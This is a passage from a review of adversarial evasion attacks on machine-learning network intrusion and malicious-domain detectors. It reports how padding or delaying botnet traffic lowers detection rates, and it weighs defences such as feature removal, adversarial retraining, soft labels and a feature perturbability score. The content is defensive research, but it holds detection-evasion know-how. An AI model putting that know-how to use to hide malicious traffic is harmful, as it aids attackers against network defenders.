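| Logistic regression | 53.2 | 49.4 | 15.0 | 65.6 | 72.5 |
| SVM | 91.4 | 69.9 | 54.2 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Extreme learning machine | 92.9 | 95.8 | 96.8 | 97.1 | 95.3 |
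| Neural network with three hidden layers | 90.2 | 88.8 | 95.2 | 98.4 | 99.6 |

Hajaj and colleagues emphasise that the extreme learning machine improved when they cut the nine features to four. The other three classifiers got worse, and the SVM lost 21 points. Every classifier scored higher with the four kept features and the four new ones than with the original nine. But tests with the new features used only a quarter of the data for training and testing, because the rest was used to calculate reputations. When Hajaj and colleagues reversed the split, the SVM with those eight features scored only 72%.

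They did not attack these final classifiers. The earlier manipulation changed only feature values, one at a time, so it doesn't show what would happen if an attacker registered a different name, changed the TTL and moved to a more reputable network together. *FENCE* (2019) presents a method for creating attacks that keep the features consistent with each other, and applies it to classifiers of malicious domains and botnet traffic. A hijacked legitimate website would be even harder to detect, because the attacker inherits the domain's age, certificate and hosting.

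### Removing the features a botnet can change

Detectors for network traffic often work with flows, which summarize the communication between two machines using measurements such as its duration and the number of bytes sent. In *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning*, Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues (2019) simulated an attacker who has infected computers inside a company and controls them from an outside server. The attacker can add short delays or junk data to the traffic without interfering with the malware. Slight increases in the duration, bytes and packets of each flow reduced the detection rates of three classifiers to about a third of their original levels.

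Apruzzese and colleagues then removed all features related to those measurements and retrained the classifiers. The attack no longer had any effect, but the classifiers became much worse at recognising unmodified malicious traffic. In *Security Analytics and Machine Learning for Cyber Detection*, Apruzzese repeated the test with more classifiers and four collections of traffic. The table gives the results for AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers and was among the five best on every collection.

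| Traffic collection | Malicious flows caught, all features | Caught under attack, all features | Caught after removal, with or without the attack | Share of alarms that were correct, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-13 | 97.0% | 40.7% | 84.1% | 97.5%, 84.9% |
| IDS2017 | 99.5% | 74.6% | 56.6% | 100%, 97.8% |
| CIC-IDS2018 | Over 99.9% | 56.3% | 94.6% | Over 99.9%, 99.7% |
| UNB-CA Botnet | 99.4% | 68.4% | 93.0% | 99.7%, 86.0% |

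Removing the features greatly improved detection under attack on three of the collections. On IDS2017, however, the detector without them caught less malicious traffic than the full detector did under attack. After removal, the average F1 score across all the classifiers Apruzzese tested ranged from 50% to 86%, depending on the collection. He advises against using this defence in real networks.

The loss is less surprising given how many features depend on the same few measurements. *Deep Reinforcement Adversarial Learning against Botnet Evasion Attacks* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2020) lists 19 features for a typical detector. Nine are durations, byte counts, packet counts or figures derived from these, such as bytes per second. Most of the others describe ports, address types and connection state.

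The researchers therefore looked for ways to keep the features. On CTU-13, the attack caused a random forest to miss 65% of the flows it would otherwise have caught. Retraining on altered flows reduced this to 38%. But Apruzzese warns that retraining doesn't protect against changes to other features, such as the ports.

In *Deep Reinforcement Adversarial Learning against Botnet Evasion Attacks*, a program learns by trial and error which small increases get a flow past the detector, and the defender then trains the detector on the modified flows. In the best cases, making these examples 1% of the training data raised the detection rate by nearly 25%. Dyrmishi and colleagues' results for the Neris botnet also suggest that retraining can work well on this kind of traffic.

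In *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues changed the training labels instead. They trained one random forest in the usual way, then used its votes as labels to train another. If 69 of 100 trees classify a flow as malicious, its new label is 0.69 instead of 1. This is meant to make the detector less sensitive to small changes near its decision boundary. They report that it improved detection under attack by up to 250%, with similar or better accuracy on unmodified traffic.

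In all of these experiments, people decided which features the attacker could change. The attacks altered the values in recorded flows, and nobody ran modified malware on a network to confirm that it still worked.

### Scoring how easily an attacker can change network traffic

elShehaby and Matrawy try to make the choice of features more systematic in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*. They score each feature from 0, for one that an attacker can't change without spoiling the attack or breaking the connection, to 1, for one that is easy to change. The score has five components:

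- **Is it a field that the connection depends on?** Addresses, ports, protocols and similar fields get 0. Everything else gets 1.
- **How many values can it take?** A feature with two values gets 0.5. The component rises steadily with the number of values and reaches 1 at 255.
- **How many other features does it correlate strongly with?** With k such features, the component is 0.5 + 0.5/2ᵏ. The reasoning is that an attacker finds it harder to change a feature in the desired direction if others have to change with it.
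- **Can the attacker reach it?** Measurements of the attacker's own packets get 1. Measurements of the server's replies or of other connections get 0, unless the attacker can influence them indirectly. They get 1 if they correlate strongly with one feature of the attacker's packets, and 0.5 if they correlate with several.
- **Does changing it mean changing the whole flow?** Means and standard deviations get 0.5 for this reason, and other features get 1.

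The final score is the fifth root of the product of the five components, so a single 0 makes the score 0. If the longest gap between the attacker's packets can take thousands of values and correlates with two other features, its components are 1, 1, 0.625, 1 and 1, and it scores 0.91. The average gap, with the same correlations, differs only in its last component, which is 0.5, and scores 0.79. The destination port scores 0.

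elShehaby and Matrawy class a feature as highly changeable if it scores at least 0.87, which is approximately the fifth root of 0.5. A feature with one component of 0.5 and four of 1 therefore still counts as highly changeable. Only features that score exactly 0 are in the safest class, and the rest are in between. In the UNSW-NB15 collection, 25 of 47 features scored 0 and 18 were highly changeable. In an improved version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the figures were 38 and 31 out of 88.

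The calculation relies partly on human judgment. Apart from features that never vary, a feature can score 0 only if the connection depends on it or the attacker can't reach it. People decide which fields the connection depends on. To determine which features the attacker can't reach, they combine their knowledge of which side sends the data with correlations that a program calculates. The other components only separate the highly changeable features from those in the middle, so they don't matter to a defender who keeps only the safest class.

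Unlike Apruzzese, elShehaby and Matrawy found that removing changeable features barely reduced performance. On UNSW-NB15, a neural network's F1 score was 95.6% with all the features and 95.4% with only the safest ones. On the other collection, all four types of classifier stayed above 99.8%. One likely reason is that their classifiers had more features left, including many measurements of the server's replies.

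The datasets may also have been too easy. Using only the safest features of UNSW-NB15, three quite different classifiers all reached 98.79% accuracy, which suggests that a few features determined nearly every classification. If those features reflect how the dataset's creators generated the attacks, the detector may do much worse on another network. elShehaby and Matrawy try to reduce this risk by replacing each destination address with its region.

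They tested the defence with an attack that adds random bytes to real recorded packets, using code published by Apruzzese and other researchers. The attack was unreliable even without the defence. It never fooled the random forest or the ordinary neural network. It succeeded against the SVM 22.5% of the time with TCP traffic and 39.4% with UDP, the two main ways of sending data over the internet. It succeeded against a convolutional neural network 38.4% of the time with UDP and never with TCP. When the detectors used only the safest features, the success rate was 0% in every case. This follows almost directly from the design, because the added bytes change packet lengths and the defence removes the features that measure them.

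Two other attacks changed feature values directly, within rules meant to keep the traffic valid. They succeeded 19.8% and 59.7% of the time against the original detectors. This time, elShehaby and Matrawy left the detectors unchanged and replaced the changeable features in incoming traffic with a fixed neutral value. Both success rates fell to 0%. Training on examples of the attacks did nearly as well, reducing the rates to 0.8% and 3.9%, but generating the examples alone took about 40 minutes per attack.

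This kind of masking needs no retraining, so a defender can use it on a detector already in service. However, the detector may depend on the masked features. On the recorded packets, masking reduced the SVM's F1 score from 98.5% to 44.2%. Adjusting the SVM's threshold and making other corrections raised the score for malicious traffic to 82%.

The score's greatest weakness is that it assumes the attacker cannot control the server's replies. This is reasonable when the target is a company's server, but in a botnet the attacker often controls both the infected computer and the server it contacts. The simulated attacker in *Deep Reinforcement Adversarial Learning against Botnet Evasion Attacks* increases both the bytes sent and the bytes received. A botnet's owner can also move the server to a different address or port, although both features score 0. A defender would therefore need separate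 scores for botnets, with fewer features in the safest class.
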